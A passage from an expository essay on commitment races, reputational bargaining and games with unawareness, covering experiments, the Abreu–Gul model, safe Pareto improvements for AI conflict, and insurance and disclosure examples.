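Refusing wouldn't help her either, because the 95 respond to what most people do, not to what she does. If more than 10 in 100 threatened everybody, she would want to keep the letterbox, because the benefit of hearing from them would outweigh the harm of hearing from the rest.

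### People who choose not to look

Taking down a letterbox is a visible way to avoid information. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people see the value of such a move. Two players each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands totaled 100 or less, each player got their demand, and otherwise both got nothing. Before the first mover made a demand, the second mover decided whether to see it, and the first mover learned of this decision.

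A second mover who looks at the first mover's demand is in a weak position. The first mover can demand 99 of the 100 points, and a second mover who cares only about points will take the one that is left. If the second mover can't see the demand, a high demand puts no pressure on them, and an even split is the obvious choice for both.

The experiment had 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen, who kept the same role for 15 rounds with changing partners. The share of second movers who chose not to look rose from under 40% in the first round to more than 85% towards the end. In another version, the first mover did not learn whether the second mover would look, and only 18% of second movers chose not to look on average. In a third version, second movers decided whether to look after the first mover had made the demand, and 11% chose not to. The table gives the second movers' average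 earnings in points.

| When the second mover decided, and who knew | Looked | Did not look |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand, and the first mover knew | 31.2 | 46.3 |
| Before the demand, and the first mover did not know | 33.7 | 21.4 |
| After the demand | 34.6 | 25.9 |

Second movers who didn't look at the first mover's demand earned about 15 points more if the first mover knew about it and earned less if the first mover didn't, as Schelling's condition implies. First movers averaged about 46 points whether or not their partner looked, because second movers who saw a greedy demand often asked for too much on purpose, which left both sides with nothing. The second movers' gain therefore came from fewer failed deals. Alice's ignorance, by contrast, leaves the normal predictor worse off.

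Participants needed practice to learn the value of commitment, even in a game this simple. Poulsen and Roos compare their result with an experiment on competing firms, in which many participants waited to see their rival's output although moving early was always better. They suggest that the value of commitment is harder to learn in more complex situations.

Conrads and Irlenbusch studied ignorance about the other side's interests with 592 participants in Cologne. A proposer offered one of two options, and a responder could accept it or reject it, which left both players with nothing. One option always paid the proposer more. A coin flip determined whether that option was better or worse for the responder, who knew the result.

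Responders often rejected the option that was bad for them if proposers knew the result of the flip, but accepted almost everything if proposers couldn't know it. In another version, proposers could find out for free but were allowed not to. Responders tended to reject bad offers less often from proposers who had chosen not to know, although Conrads and Irlenbusch had expected them to punish deliberate ignorance. The advantage to ignorant proposers was clearer when an attempt to find out failed half the time, so that responders couldn't tell whether an ignorant proposer had tried.

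These proposers benefited because people forgive unintended harm, but a predictor who cares only about payoffs would not take intent into account. Ignorance does not always help people either. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite a 1982 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which informed negotiators tended to exploit uninformed ones. They also describe a 2007 experiment by Poulsen and Tan in which responders stated the lowest offer they would accept, and set it higher when proposers could read it in advance. People can therefore choose a tougher policy because others are able to foresee it.

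In all these experiments, the people who avoided information knew what they were avoiding. A second mover knows that a demand between 0 and 100 is coming. The unaware Alice can't decide to avoid learning about crazy drivers, because she would have to think of them to make that decision. The most she can do is adopt a general rule, such as the closed-minded one, that stops her from acting on any new possibility.

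### Committing before thinking

Kokotajlo's other objection was that an agent doesn't need a message to learn of a threat, because it can work out what its opponent will do. Even an agent that refuses to revise its policy in response to observations has to build its hypotheses and prior by reasoning, which takes many steps. Suppose that after three steps Alice sees that standing firm would make a predictor swerve, and that after ten she would work out that her opponent has committed to standing firm. His commitment can influence her only if she reasons as far as the tenth step before settling her policy, and not if she settles it after the third.

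Each side therefore has a reason to stop thinking early, and especially to commit before it considers what the other will do. Again, the order of the reasoning matters rather than when it happens. Kokotajlo said he had this form of the problem in mind when he wrote his 2019 post. He found it plausible that ignoring observations helps somewhat, but thought the race would continue in the agents' reasoning.

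Like Soto, he doubted that an agent can separate observation from calculation and then reconstruct the prior it would have had without the observations. Macé and colleagues conceded part of this. Suppose that Omega bets on a mathematical claim instead of a coin, and that the agent first hears of the claim together with its proof. An open-minded agent should ask what probability it would have given the claim beforehand, and nobody knows how to set such probabilities. They replied that every decision theory that needs priors over mathematical claims has this difficulty. They added that open-mindedness is meant, at least partly, to deal with the gradual building of hypotheses. That applies to hypotheses the agent has missed, but an opponent has no reason to wait while the agent looks for them.

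In another discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could choose the order of its thoughts. It could keep reasoning about bargaining in general, and wait to consider what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a strategy that withstands them. He expected AI systems to handle these conflicts at least as well as people do, but he still considered the problem one of his highest priorities.

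*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, bases its solution to commitment races on this idea (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that agents don't have to hurry. They can think for as long as they like, provided they bind themselves before they simulate the other side and read its commitment. A threat then reaches only an agent that can no longer give in, so nobody gains by making one.

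Two agents that commit blindly may still make incompatible demands, and the author proposed graded penalties to keep the damage small. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty shrinks the other side's share and so triggers a further penalty, until both sides have 47%, only 3 points less than an even split. Larger overlaps do much more harm. If both sides demand 60%, the same rule leaves each with 20%. The author relied on superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well.

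Within days the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that follows this advice could add an exception and yield to opponents that committed to an ultimatum before they could have taken the exception into account. Yielding to these opponents avoids a fight, and the exception can't encourage others to commit because it excludes everyone it might have influenced. But if agents reason this way, an opponent that commits without thinking gets what it wants, and the race may start again. The author still thought the penalties could keep a small overlap from growing into a disaster.

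This exception rests on the same reasoning that leads Alice to yield when she thinks crazy drivers are common enough. A commenter on the 2025 post argued that refusing an immovable opponent punishes the earlier decision to become immovable. If most immovable opponents were former schemers who had hidden their origins, people would suspect them all and refuse. The post's author thought this might be the better account of how such races end, but was no longer sure that they end fairly.

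### If neither side looks

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argued that even highly capable agents are not guaranteed to avoid a fight. Each side chooses its demands while still uncertain about the other, and a risky demand can be the best choice at that point, even though both sides would prefer almost any deal to a fight once the fight has happened.

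DiGiovanni agreed that open-minded updatelessness can repair a bad commitment when an agent's demands clash with another's only because it never thought of the other's standard of fairness. The agent can then revise its policy. The more basic difficulty is that each agent has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other's. If both ignore the other's demand, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

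Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs, and each gets −0.5 when both swerve. Daring is then the better choice for a driver who is more than about 95% sure that the other will swerve. If both drivers are that confident, they will crash, although each chose correctly given their own prior. Becoming more capable doesn't necessarily lead agents to share a prior.

A common answer is that every agent should make a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni replied that this works only if nearly all agents adopt it, or if the others adjust their demands to it. An agent that stays firm because it expects others to adjust should expect some of them to reason the same way. Skill at solving problems alone, or at cooperating when everyone wants the same outcome, may not carry over to bargaining, where the parties want different outcomes. DiGiovanni still expected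 that capable agents would probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thought the usual arguments for expecting this were too weak.

### A delay before commitments bind

The race is less dangerous if both sides have time to notice a clash. Under the proposed Boomerang protocol, agents publish their commitments through a shared system that timestamps them, such as a blockchain or an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker can withdraw it before then. Each agent submits its final decision encrypted before the delay ends and reveals it afterwards. Only the agent that published later may make its decision depend on the other's.

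Suppose Alice publishes a commitment to dare, and Bob publishes the same one a second later, before he has seen hers. With ordinary commitments, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "I withdraw if Alice does not". If Alice then keeps her commitment, Bob swerves. He could still insist on daring, but both know that Alice committed first, and he has a safe alternative. A further rule lets them use the delay to agree on something better for both, such as stopping their cars in return for a small payment.

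The system has to be the only convenient place to make commitments, because an agent that wants to bind itself immediately will otherwise do so elsewhere. The proposal describes this as its hardest part. An agent might also bind itself through an intermediary, or insist on daring to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Dagon made the same objection to this protocol as to open-minded revision.

The delay prevents accidental crashes, but an adversary can still exploit Alice. The protocol favours whoever publishes first, so agents still race to publish. If an adversary publishes a kind of commitment that Alice has never thought of, the delay gives her time to become aware of it, revise her prior and give way. The delay also has no effect on commitments that consist of a settled way of making decisions, because an opponent can work these out by reasoning before anyone publishes.

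### Making conflict less harmful

An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that aims to prevent disastrous conflicts between powerful AI systems, takes another approach. It starts with a case in which two AI systems each instruct a successor to demand 60% of something, and discover the clash only when neither can back out. Either could have promised to lower its demand if they clashed, but each may fear that the other would respond by demanding more.

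The agenda therefore focuses on what Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) called safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. They make the same demands as before, but arrange for a failed negotiation to do less damage.

In one method, an agent that fears threats against something it values adopts a surrogate goal, an additional goal that matters to nobody else, such as keeping a certain vase in one piece. It gives in to threats against the vase as often as it would have to threats against the original target. If a threatener would rather smash the vase than carry out his original threat, he will threaten the vase instead, and when the agent refuses, it loses only the vase. In another method, both sides agree that if their demands clash, they will still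 fight, but neither will use its most destructive weapon.

In a version of Alice's game, suppose that thick bumpers would reduce each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 2. If p is 0.05, Alice stands firm with or without bumpers, and they reduce her expected loss from 0.5 to 0.1. If p is 0.2, she yields without bumpers and loses 1. With bumpers she would lose only 0.4 by standing firm, so she would like to change her policy. But the normal predictor would then have to swerve, and he would lose the advantage he had when she yielded. He will agree to the bumpers only if she continues to yield.

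Safe Pareto improvements of this kind preserve each side's bargaining power, including an adversary's power over Alice. If she yields to the normal predictor when her awareness grows, she still yields to him once the bumpers are in place. The bumpers help her only in encounters that would have ended in a crash.

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats the incentive to demand more as an open problem. An agent that expects a mild fallback may demand more from the start, and its counterpart, expecting this, may refuse to take part. In DiGiovanni's example, a hostile AI believes that a friendly AI will back down for fear of a costly conflict. The hostile AI therefore rejects a procedure that would make conflict less costly, because the friendly AI would then demand more. The friendly AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the hostile AI had rejected the procedure.

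In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. In Alice's game, a crash would then leave her no worse off than swerving would. The Center on Long-Term Risk still wants to relax some of the assumptions behind this result, including those about what the agents believe and can verify.

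Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, so an agent that commits before it has thought of them may lose the chance to use them. Its developers could also accidentally prevent it from using them, for example by forbidding it to change its values without human approval, even in a war when no human is available to approve the change. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. It plans to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out these improvements. In its informal experience, these models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

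## Bargaining with opponents who might be stubborn

The normal predictor beats Alice by behaving like a driver who never gives way. He needs awareness growth because she has not thought of such drivers, but the same imitation also works on people who are already aware of every possibility. Economists have studied it in bargaining, where each side knows from the start that the other may be someone who never lowers a demand. Neither side can foresee the other's policy, so each has to infer it from how long the other holds out.

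*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) sets out the standard model. Suppose Alice and Bob want to divide a pie, and each may be flexible or stubborn. A stubborn person always demands the same share, accepts any offer of at least that much, and refuses anything less. A flexible person cares only about how much they get and how soon. Each knows how impatient the other is and how likely the other is to be stubborn, but not which type the other is.

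### From opening demands to a waiting contest

Bob makes the first demand, which is always the same if he is stubborn and, if he is flexible, is one that some stubborn person would make. Alice can accept it or make an incompatible demand of her own, which Bob can then accept. If he doesn't, they both wait, and either can end the contest at any moment by accepting the other's demand. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Two stubborn people never agree, so they both get nothing.

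Real bargainers can also make offers between these two demands, but Abreu and Gul prove that this makes almost no difference if both sides can make offers frequently. Suppose Alice has been demanding 60% and now suggests 55%. A stubborn person would never do that, so Bob learns that she is flexible, while she still doesn't know whether he is. Abreu and Gul build on a 1991 result by the economist Roger Myerson to show that she will then accept Bob's full demand almost immediately.

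*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of this research, explains why. Alice would keep refusing only if she expected Bob to soften soon. Each time he doesn't, she has to think it more likely that he is stubborn, so she will give in by some latest date. As that date approaches, even if Bob is flexible, he would rather wait for it than soften. Alice can work this out, so she has no reason to hold out until then. The same argument applies to any earlier date, so she gives in at once.

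A flexible bargainer therefore can't improve her position by conceding a little. She has to copy a stubborn person exactly or accept the other side's demand. This result depends on stubborn people being completely inflexible. Abreu and Gul, crediting a referee, give a counterexample in which a stubborn person demands a certain share but would settle for 80% of it. Intermediate offers could then succeed, and the bargaining procedure could affect the outcome.

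### How quickly each side gives in

In equilibrium, a flexible person gives in at a random time. Bob's rate of giving in must make Alice indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer. She would always wait if his rate were higher, and give in immediately if it were lower.

Let a be Alice's demand, b Bob's demand, and r Alice's discount rate, which measures her impatience. She gets 1 − b if she accepts, so waiting costs her r(1 − b) per unit of time. If Bob gives in, she gets a instead of 1 − b, a gain of a + b − 1. Let λ be the rate at which she can expect him to give in, given that she doesn't know whether he is stubborn. She is indifferent when the cost of waiting equals the expected gain:

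r × (1 − b) = λ × (a + b − 1)

λ = r(1 − b) / (a + b − 1)

Abreu and Gul derive this rate. Bob's rate depends on Alice's impatience, because a more impatient Alice will wait only if he is more likely to give in soon. Her rate follows from the same formula with their roles reversed.

Only flexible people give in, so anyone who holds out looks more and more likely to be stubborn. Alice and Bob must become certain of each other's stubbornness at the same moment. Suppose Alice became certain first. If she were flexible, she would then give in at once. Bob would foresee this and stop giving in shortly beforehand, so he would not be giving in at the constant rate that keeps her indifferent between holding out and giving in.

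The rate λ is an average over both types, so a flexible person gives in faster than λ to make up for the stubborn ones who never do. Suppose someone is stubborn with probability z and doesn't give in at the very start. The probability that they are still holding out at time t is then e^(−λt). When it has fallen to z, every flexible person would have given in, and the other side is certain that this one is stubborn. That takes:

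T = −ln(z) / λ

If Alice's T is longer than Bob's, she has to give in at the start with some probability. If she doesn't give in, she immediately looks more stubborn, by just enough that she and Bob finish at the same time. Fanning and Wolitzky compare this to a race in which the slower runner gets a head start.

### A worked example

Suppose both demand 0.6 of the pie and have a discount rate of 0.1 per year. Bob is stubborn with probability 0.10 and Alice with probability 0.01. Each gives in at this rate:

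λ = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per year

Waiting costs a flexible person 0.04 per year, and a rate of 0.2 per year of gaining 0.2 is also worth 0.04. Bob would need about 11.5 years to convince Alice that he was stubborn, and she would need about 23 years to convince him. She therefore has to give in at the start with some probability. Abreu and Gul's formula for it is:

1 − 0.01 × e^(0.2 × 11.5) = 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9

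To see why, imagine a hundred Alices, one of them stubborn. If 90 of the others give in immediately, ten remain, including the stubborn one. An Alice who has not given in is now stubborn with probability 0.10, the same as Bob, so she and Bob are evenly matched from then on.

| Time without agreement | Probability that Bob is stubborn | Probability that Alice is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone can give in | 10% | 1% |
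| Just after the start | 10% | 10% |
| 5 years | 27% | 27% |
| 10 years | 74% | 74% |
| About 11.5 years | 100% | 100% |

A flexible Bob expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, nearly his full demand, although Alice knows that he is probably flexible. She expects 0.4, no more than she would get by accepting at once. Both are stubborn in one case in a thousand, and then they never agree.

In Chicken, Alice yields only if her prior for the crazy type is above 1/10, but there is no such threshold here. If the two probabilities were 0.02 and 0.002, she would still give in at the start with probability 0.9, because only the ratio between them matters when the rates are equal. The contest would last longer, however. As Abreu and Gul point out, irrationality that is unlikely at first can become very likely once people have watched each other's behaviour.

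If Alice and Bob were equally likely to be stubborn, neither would give in at the start. Each would expect 0.4 of the pie if flexible and slightly less if stubborn, so together they would lose at least a fifth of it to delay.

### Choosing which demand to copy

When stubborn people differ in what they demand, a flexible person has to choose which of them to copy. A larger demand brings more if the other side accepts it, but makes the contest harder to win. The formula for λ implies that someone who demands more gives in more slowly, and so takes longer to convince the other side that they are stubborn. A demand is also weaker evidence of stubbornness if many flexible people make it.

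Fanning and Wolitzky describe a version by Kambe (1999) in which both sides start out flexible and can demand anything, but may then become attached to their demands. They choose demands that add up to the whole pie and would make the waiting contest a tie. If Bob becomes attached with probability 0.10 and Alice with probability 0.01, and they are equally patient, he demands two thirds, she demands one third, and they agree immediately. Bob is ten times as likely as Alice to become attached but gets only twice as much, because the time a player needs to convince the other that he or she is attached depends on the logarithm of that player's probability of becoming attached.

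As stubborn people become very rare on both sides, patience determines the outcome. If Bob's discount rate is twice Alice's, he gets about a third of the pie and she gets two thirds, provided there are enough possible demands to copy and neither side's stubborn types become rare much faster than the other's. When the starting probabilities of stubbornness are tiny, the contest lasts so long that a faster rate of giving in outweighs any fixed advantage in those probabilities. Delay also disappears in this limit.

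Stubborn people could also follow more complicated plans, such as raising their demands over time or punishing certain offers. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, Abreu and Pearce (2007) found that such plans do not change the outcome in the limit, as long as a particular simple type of stubborn person is also possible. Wolitzky (2011) noted that this result requires stubborn people to announce their plans truthfully at the start.

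### Why stubborn people might exist at all

Abreu and Gul take the probabilities of stubborn types as given. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, try to explain why stubborn people exist, which kinds there are and how common they are. They look for evolutionarily stable populations, roughly those in which newcomers who behave differently would not do better and spread. They assume that flexible people's more sophisticated behaviour lowers their payoff, by an amount that can be arbitrarily small.

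A simplified calculation, which is not Abreu and Sethi's own model, shows why even a tiny cost matters. Suppose everyone demands 0.6 with a discount rate of 0.1, and a share z of the population is stubborn. Flexible people expect 0.4 before paying for their sophistication. Stubborn people do just as well against flexible opponents. They do worse only against each other, because a flexible person would eventually have given in and got 0.4, at a time when waiting had reduced its value. The average disadvantage of being stubborn is:

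0.4 × z × e^(−0.1T) = 0.4 × z^1.5

If nobody is stubborn, flexibility has no advantage over stubbornness, so stubborn people spread if being flexible lowers a person's payoff at all. As they become more common, they meet each other more often and their advantage disappears. If flexibility lowers the payoff by 0.0004, the population settles at about 1% stubborn people. For the population to settle at 10%, flexibility would have to lower the payoff by about 0.013, roughly 3% of what a flexible person gets.

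Macé and colleagues, citing Abreu and Sethi, suggest that evolution might have given Alice's opponent a preference for crashing. Such reasoning gives her reason to take the crazy type seriously even if she has never met one. It doesn't show that she should assign that type a probability above 1/10, because the share of such people depends on how much of a disadvantage flexibility is and what happens when two stubborn people meet.

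### Imitation in the laboratory

Abreu and Gul's model predicts that flexible people will copy stubborn ones. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer, 2015) tested this in a series of laboratory experiments by introducing bargainers who were stubborn in their demands, which gave everyone else a reason to build a reputation for toughness. Participants did copy the stubborn bargainers, and the researchers describe the data as qualitatively consistent with the theory.

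This supports the claim that people imitate stubbornness when they know it is possible, but qualitative agreement is weaker evidence for exact predictions, such as the 0.9 in the example. The experimenters also supplied the stubborn bargainers, whereas people outside the laboratory have to guess how common they are. Fanning and Wolitzky acknowledge that real bargainers may not know very precisely how likely their opponents are to be committed to particular positions.

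### Thinking of stubborn opponents halfway through

Abreu and Gul assume that both sides know the probabilities of all the types from the start. This assumption fails if Alice has never thought of stubborn people. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) uses several versions of one game, as Heifetz and colleagues' model does, and shows that a generalised form of equilibrium exists even if the players have no common prior.

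*Self-confirming Games* (2017) considers what happens after a discovery. In one example, a player can do a job herself or delegate it to someone who has three actions available, only two of which she knows about. She delegates, he takes the action she didn't know about, and she gets 0 while he gets 10. The next time, they play a "discovered version" of the game in which she knows about all three. But if Alice discovers in the middle of a negotiation that her opponent might be stubborn, she can't start again with a different opening demand.

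None of these works solves that case, so what follows is inferred from Abreu and Gul's model. Suppose Alice thinks that everybody is flexible. Two equally patient flexible people would be expected to split the pie evenly, so she offers Bob half. He keeps demanding 0.6, and after a year she realises that he may be stubborn. Her offer has already shown him that she is flexible, so she gives in and gets 0.4, worth about 0.36 when discounted to the start. If she had known about stubborn people all along, she would have expected 0.4, so her late discovery hurt her only by delaying the agreement.

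Alice loses much more if she starts with the stronger reputation. Suppose she is stubborn with probability 0.10 and Bob with probability 0.01. If she had known about stubborn types, she could have demanded 0.6 and expected to get 0.58. Instead, not knowing that her reputation is valuable, she offers half, which reveals that she is flexible and leaves her with 0.36.

Alice might instead demand 0.6 from the start because she is sure that Bob will soon give in. She then behaves like a stubborn person without meaning to copy one. In the original example, where Bob has the stronger reputation, he can't make her give in by holding out while she is unaware of stubborn types. If he is flexible, he can get 0.4 by giving in, but he can expect 0.58 if he makes her aware of these types and the usual contest begins. He therefore has a reason to mention them. A stubborn Bob has the same reason, so Alice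 can't tell from the remark which type he is.

These answers assume that Alice reconsiders as the negotiation goes on. An updateless Alice whose policy Bob can foresee can do better by holding out for slightly more than four years and then accepting his demand. A flexible Bob would rather have 0.4 now than 0.6 after that long, so he gives in at once and she gets 0.6. Against a stubborn Bob, she eventually gets 0.4, worth about 0.27 at the start. If he is stubborn with probability 0.10, she expects about 0.57, and this policy beats accepting immediately as long as that probability is below 0.6.

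Delay works here much as a small chance of crashing does in Chicken. If Alice is open-minded and first thinks of stubborn people after a year, she can still choose this policy, because she has only waited so far. She would then give in early only if Bob convinced her that well over half of her possible opponents are stubborn. In Abreu and Gul's contest, however, Bob can't see her policy, and she can't make him believe she will hold out for four years.

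## Choosing whether to tell: a concert, an insurance policy and an election

In Alice's game, the normal predictor gains by making her aware of the crazy type. In other situations, the informed party does better to keep quiet, and the unaware party loses as a result. Economists model both kinds of situation as games with unawareness, in which some players have not conceived of everything that can happen. Heifetz and colleagues use a choice of concerts to introduce their model, which consists of several game trees and also fits Alice's game.

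### The concert Colin has not heard of

Rowena and Colin want to spend the evening together but disagree about music. Rowena chooses a row of the table, and Colin chooses a column. Each cell gives Rowena's payoff first.

| | Colin: Bach | Colin: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Rowena: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

There is also a Mozart concert in town. Rowena knows about it, but Colin has never thought of it. She can tell him before they each choose, and then they face a larger table:

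| | Colin: Bach | Colin: Stravinsky | Colin: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowena: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Rowena: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Rowena: Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Once Colin has heard about the Mozart concert, he goes to it whatever he expects Rowena to do, because it gives him at least 4 and the other concerts give him at most 3. Rowena therefore goes too, and she gets 2 while he gets 6.

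If she says nothing, Colin chooses between Bach and Stravinsky. Let b be the probability, in Rowena's view, that he chooses Bach. Going to Bach is then worth 3b to her, and going to Stravinsky is worth 1 − b. Stravinsky can never give her more than 1, so silence beats the 2 she gets from telling him only if:

3b > 2, or b > 2/3

She tells him if she thinks the probability is below 2/3. At b = 1/2, for example, keeping quiet is worth only 1.5. (The proof in the paper gives a threshold of 1/4, but that is where Rowena starts to prefer Bach to Stravinsky once she has already decided to keep quiet.)

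If she keeps quiet and they both go to Bach, she gets 1 more than if she had told him, and Colin gets 5 less. If the payoffs were money, he could pay her 2 for the information and both would be better off, but he can't offer to buy information about something he has never thought of.

### When Colin can interpret a refusal

Suppose instead that Colin knows about the Mozart concert, but it is in a distant town and he can get there only if Rowena lends him her car. If she lends it, she gets 2 as before. If she refuses, she gives up a certain 2, and she can get more only if they both go to Bach. Colin therefore concludes that she is going to Bach and joins her. Rowena foresees this, keeps the car and gets 3. Game theorists use the term forward induction for inferring what a player will do next from what she has already done.

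If Colin has never thought of the Mozart concert, he can't reason this way, because he doesn't know that Rowena has kept anything from him. Bach and Stravinsky both remain reasonable choices for him, so Rowena takes a risk by staying silent. His unawareness can therefore benefit him. He gets 6 if he doesn't know about the concert and she is unsure enough of his choice to tell him, but only 1 if he already knows about it and needs her car.

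With other payoffs, unawareness makes a player easier to predict. *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper 2011, last revised April 2026) gives an example in which Colin, unaware of one option, has a single best choice whatever Rowena does. She knows what he will choose, doesn't tell him about the option, and takes it herself. If Colin knows about the option but can't choose it, he knows that Rowena may choose it, and she can no longer tell which of his two remaining options he will take.

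### A tree for each state of mind

As in Alice's game, the two players have different trees. Rowena's begins with her decision whether to tell Colin about the Mozart concert. Colin's contains only the choice between Bach and Stravinsky, so it leaves out both the Mozart concert and her decision not to mention it. Rowena can use his smaller tree to work out what he might do. The trees can also describe a player who is unsure or mistaken about what the other has thought of.

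Such a mistake can do harm even if both players know every move. In an example from *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg 2021), one player wrongly believes that one of her moves is secret. She expects the other player to act as if the move did not exist, and uses it to take advantage of him. He knows about both the move and her mistake, so he prepares for the move. She gets 0 and he gets 1, whereas each would have got 2 in the ordinary equilibrium.

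Heifetz and colleagues explain why all this can't be turned into an ordinary game that opens with a random draw of the true tree. In an ordinary game, players have a prior over every random event and update it by conditioning. A player who is unaware of something is certain of her own tree, and may then switch to a larger one even though nothing in play contradicted the smaller one. In the model, she also can't anticipate the switch, because at each point she expects to keep seeing the game as she does now.

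### What an insurer leaves out

*Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) studies an announcer who can make a decision maker aware of new possibilities before she acts. According to Heifetz and colleagues, the decision maker in Ozbay's solution uses forward induction to interpret the announcement. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) applies a similar idea to insurance. A single insurer knows every kind of damage an object could suffer and how likely each kind is, but the owner has thought of only some of them. If the insurer mentions a new kind in the policy, the owner has to judge for herself how likely it is, because she has no reason to believe any probability he states.

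In one of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, an object worth 10 has a 1% chance of suffering damage of 8.79 and a 99% chance of suffering damage of 9. The owner has thought only of the smaller damage, so she regards it as certain and will pay up to 8.79 for cover against it. The insurer charges 8.79 and pays out in only 1% of cases, for an average profit of about 8.70. If he mentioned the larger damage, the owner would pay at most 9 for full cover and he would pay out almost 9 on average, so he profits far more by keeping quiet. The owner believes her policy covers everything, but she usually suffers the larger damage, which it does not cover.

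More generally, the insurer should mention a new kind of damage if doing so raises the premium he can charge by more than it raises his average payout. If the owner has already thought of the most expensive kinds, the insurer has no reason to mention the others.

He has more to gain from telling in another of the examples. The object is worth 1,000, and the damage is 100 with a probability of 99% and 900 with a probability of 1%. The owner has again thought only of the smaller damage. She is averse to risk and values any final amount of wealth by its square root. If she gives the larger damage a probability of q after hearing about it, the highest premium k she will pay for full cover is:

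k = 1,000 − (30 − 20q)²

The table gives the results for several values of q. The silent case and the 99% case are Filiz-Ozbay's, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Owner's probability for the larger damage | Premium | Insurer's average profit | What the owner is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has not heard of it | 100 | 1 | 900, or nothing one time in a hundred |
| 0.5% | 106 | −2 | 894 |
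| 1% (correct) | 112 | 4 | 888 |
| 1.5% | 118 | 10 | 882 |
| 75% | 775 | 667 | 225 |
| 99% | 896 | 788 | 104 |

If the insurer keeps quiet, the owner faces a gamble that she would value at about 882 if she understood it. Telling her therefore benefits her only if she then gives the larger damage a probability below 1.5%, and it benefits the insurer if she gives it a probability above about 0.75%. Between these figures, both gain. Above 1.5%, the insurer profits by alarming her, much as the normal predictor profits when Alice overestimates how common crazy drivers are.

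The owner has some protection if she asks why the insurer told her. If she gives the larger damage a probability of 99%, she calculates that he earns only about 4 by selling her full cover, and would have earned 99 by covering the smaller damage and not mentioning the larger one. His offer then makes no sense, so she should doubt her estimate. Filiz-Ozbay calls a belief consistent if the insurer's offer is his best one according to that belief, which rules out the 99%. But the test is quite lenient. If she gives the larger damage a probability of q, she calculates that the insurer earns 400q(1 − q) by telling her and 100q by keeping quiet, so every estimate up to 75% passes if we compare only these two offers. At 75%, she pays 775 for cover that costs him 108 on average.

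Filiz-Ozbay proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the insurer mentions nothing new, and that it always passes the test, because the owner has nothing to explain when he stays silent. But this result depends on what she would have believed if he had told her. In the example with damages of 100 and 900, he stays silent only if he expects that, if he told her, she would assign the larger damage a probability of less than about 0.75%, which is below its true probability.

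The insurance example also shows how unawareness differs from a probability of zero. An owner who has never thought of the larger damage pays at most 100, and so does one who has considered it and given it zero probability. If the policy mentions the larger damage, the owner who was unaware of it has to give it some probability and may pay more. The owner who gave it zero probability has no reason to change her mind, because the insurer doesn't know which damage will happen, so his offer isn't evidence about it. In Heifetz and colleagues' example of an expert adviser, it was the person with the zero probability who changed her mind, because the adviser had seen the true state and his advice was therefore evidence.

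### Rivals who have a reason to tell

The insurer in these examples has no competitors. Suppose that several insurers cover only the damage of 100, and that competition has reduced the premium to 99, the average cost of that cover. One of them could now mention the damage of 900 and offer to cover both for 115. The owner sees that the other insurers would lose money at 99 if the smaller damage were certain, so the larger one must have a probability of at least 1%. At 1% she would pay up to about 116 for full cover, so she switches, and the insurer who told her makes an average profit of 7. (These figures extend Filiz-Ozbay's example.)

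Filiz-Ozbay proves that when insurers compete, there is an equilibrium in which every insurer offers full cover against everything at cost, which is 108 in this example. Filiz-Ozbay also shows that in every equilibrium where the insurers make identical offers, the owner learns of something new if she has missed at least one kind of damage that would be as bad for her as facing the known risks without insurance. If everything she has missed is less serious than that, competing insurers may still leave gaps.

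Competition matters for a related reason when the informed party can prove what it says. Suppose a seller's goods have a quality from 1 to 5, which he can prove but not fake. A seller with a 5 proves it. Buyers then conclude that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 proves it too, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unraveling. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, show that unraveling can fail if the buyer is unaware of one aspect of quality. For example, a buyer who has never thought about how a car performs in a crash draws no conclusion from a seller's silence about it. Heifetz and his coauthors report that an experiment by Li and Schipper found some support for this prediction.

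Unlike the insurance buyer, who didn't know what to ask, a voter can learn what to ask from a candidate's opponent. Suppose a voter has never heard of a plan to build a runway near her house. A candidate who supports the runway would rather not mention it, and if he ran unopposed, she would not wonder about his position. An opponent who is against the runway has a reason to tell her. Once she knows about the plan, she can treat the first candidate's silence as a sign that he supports it.

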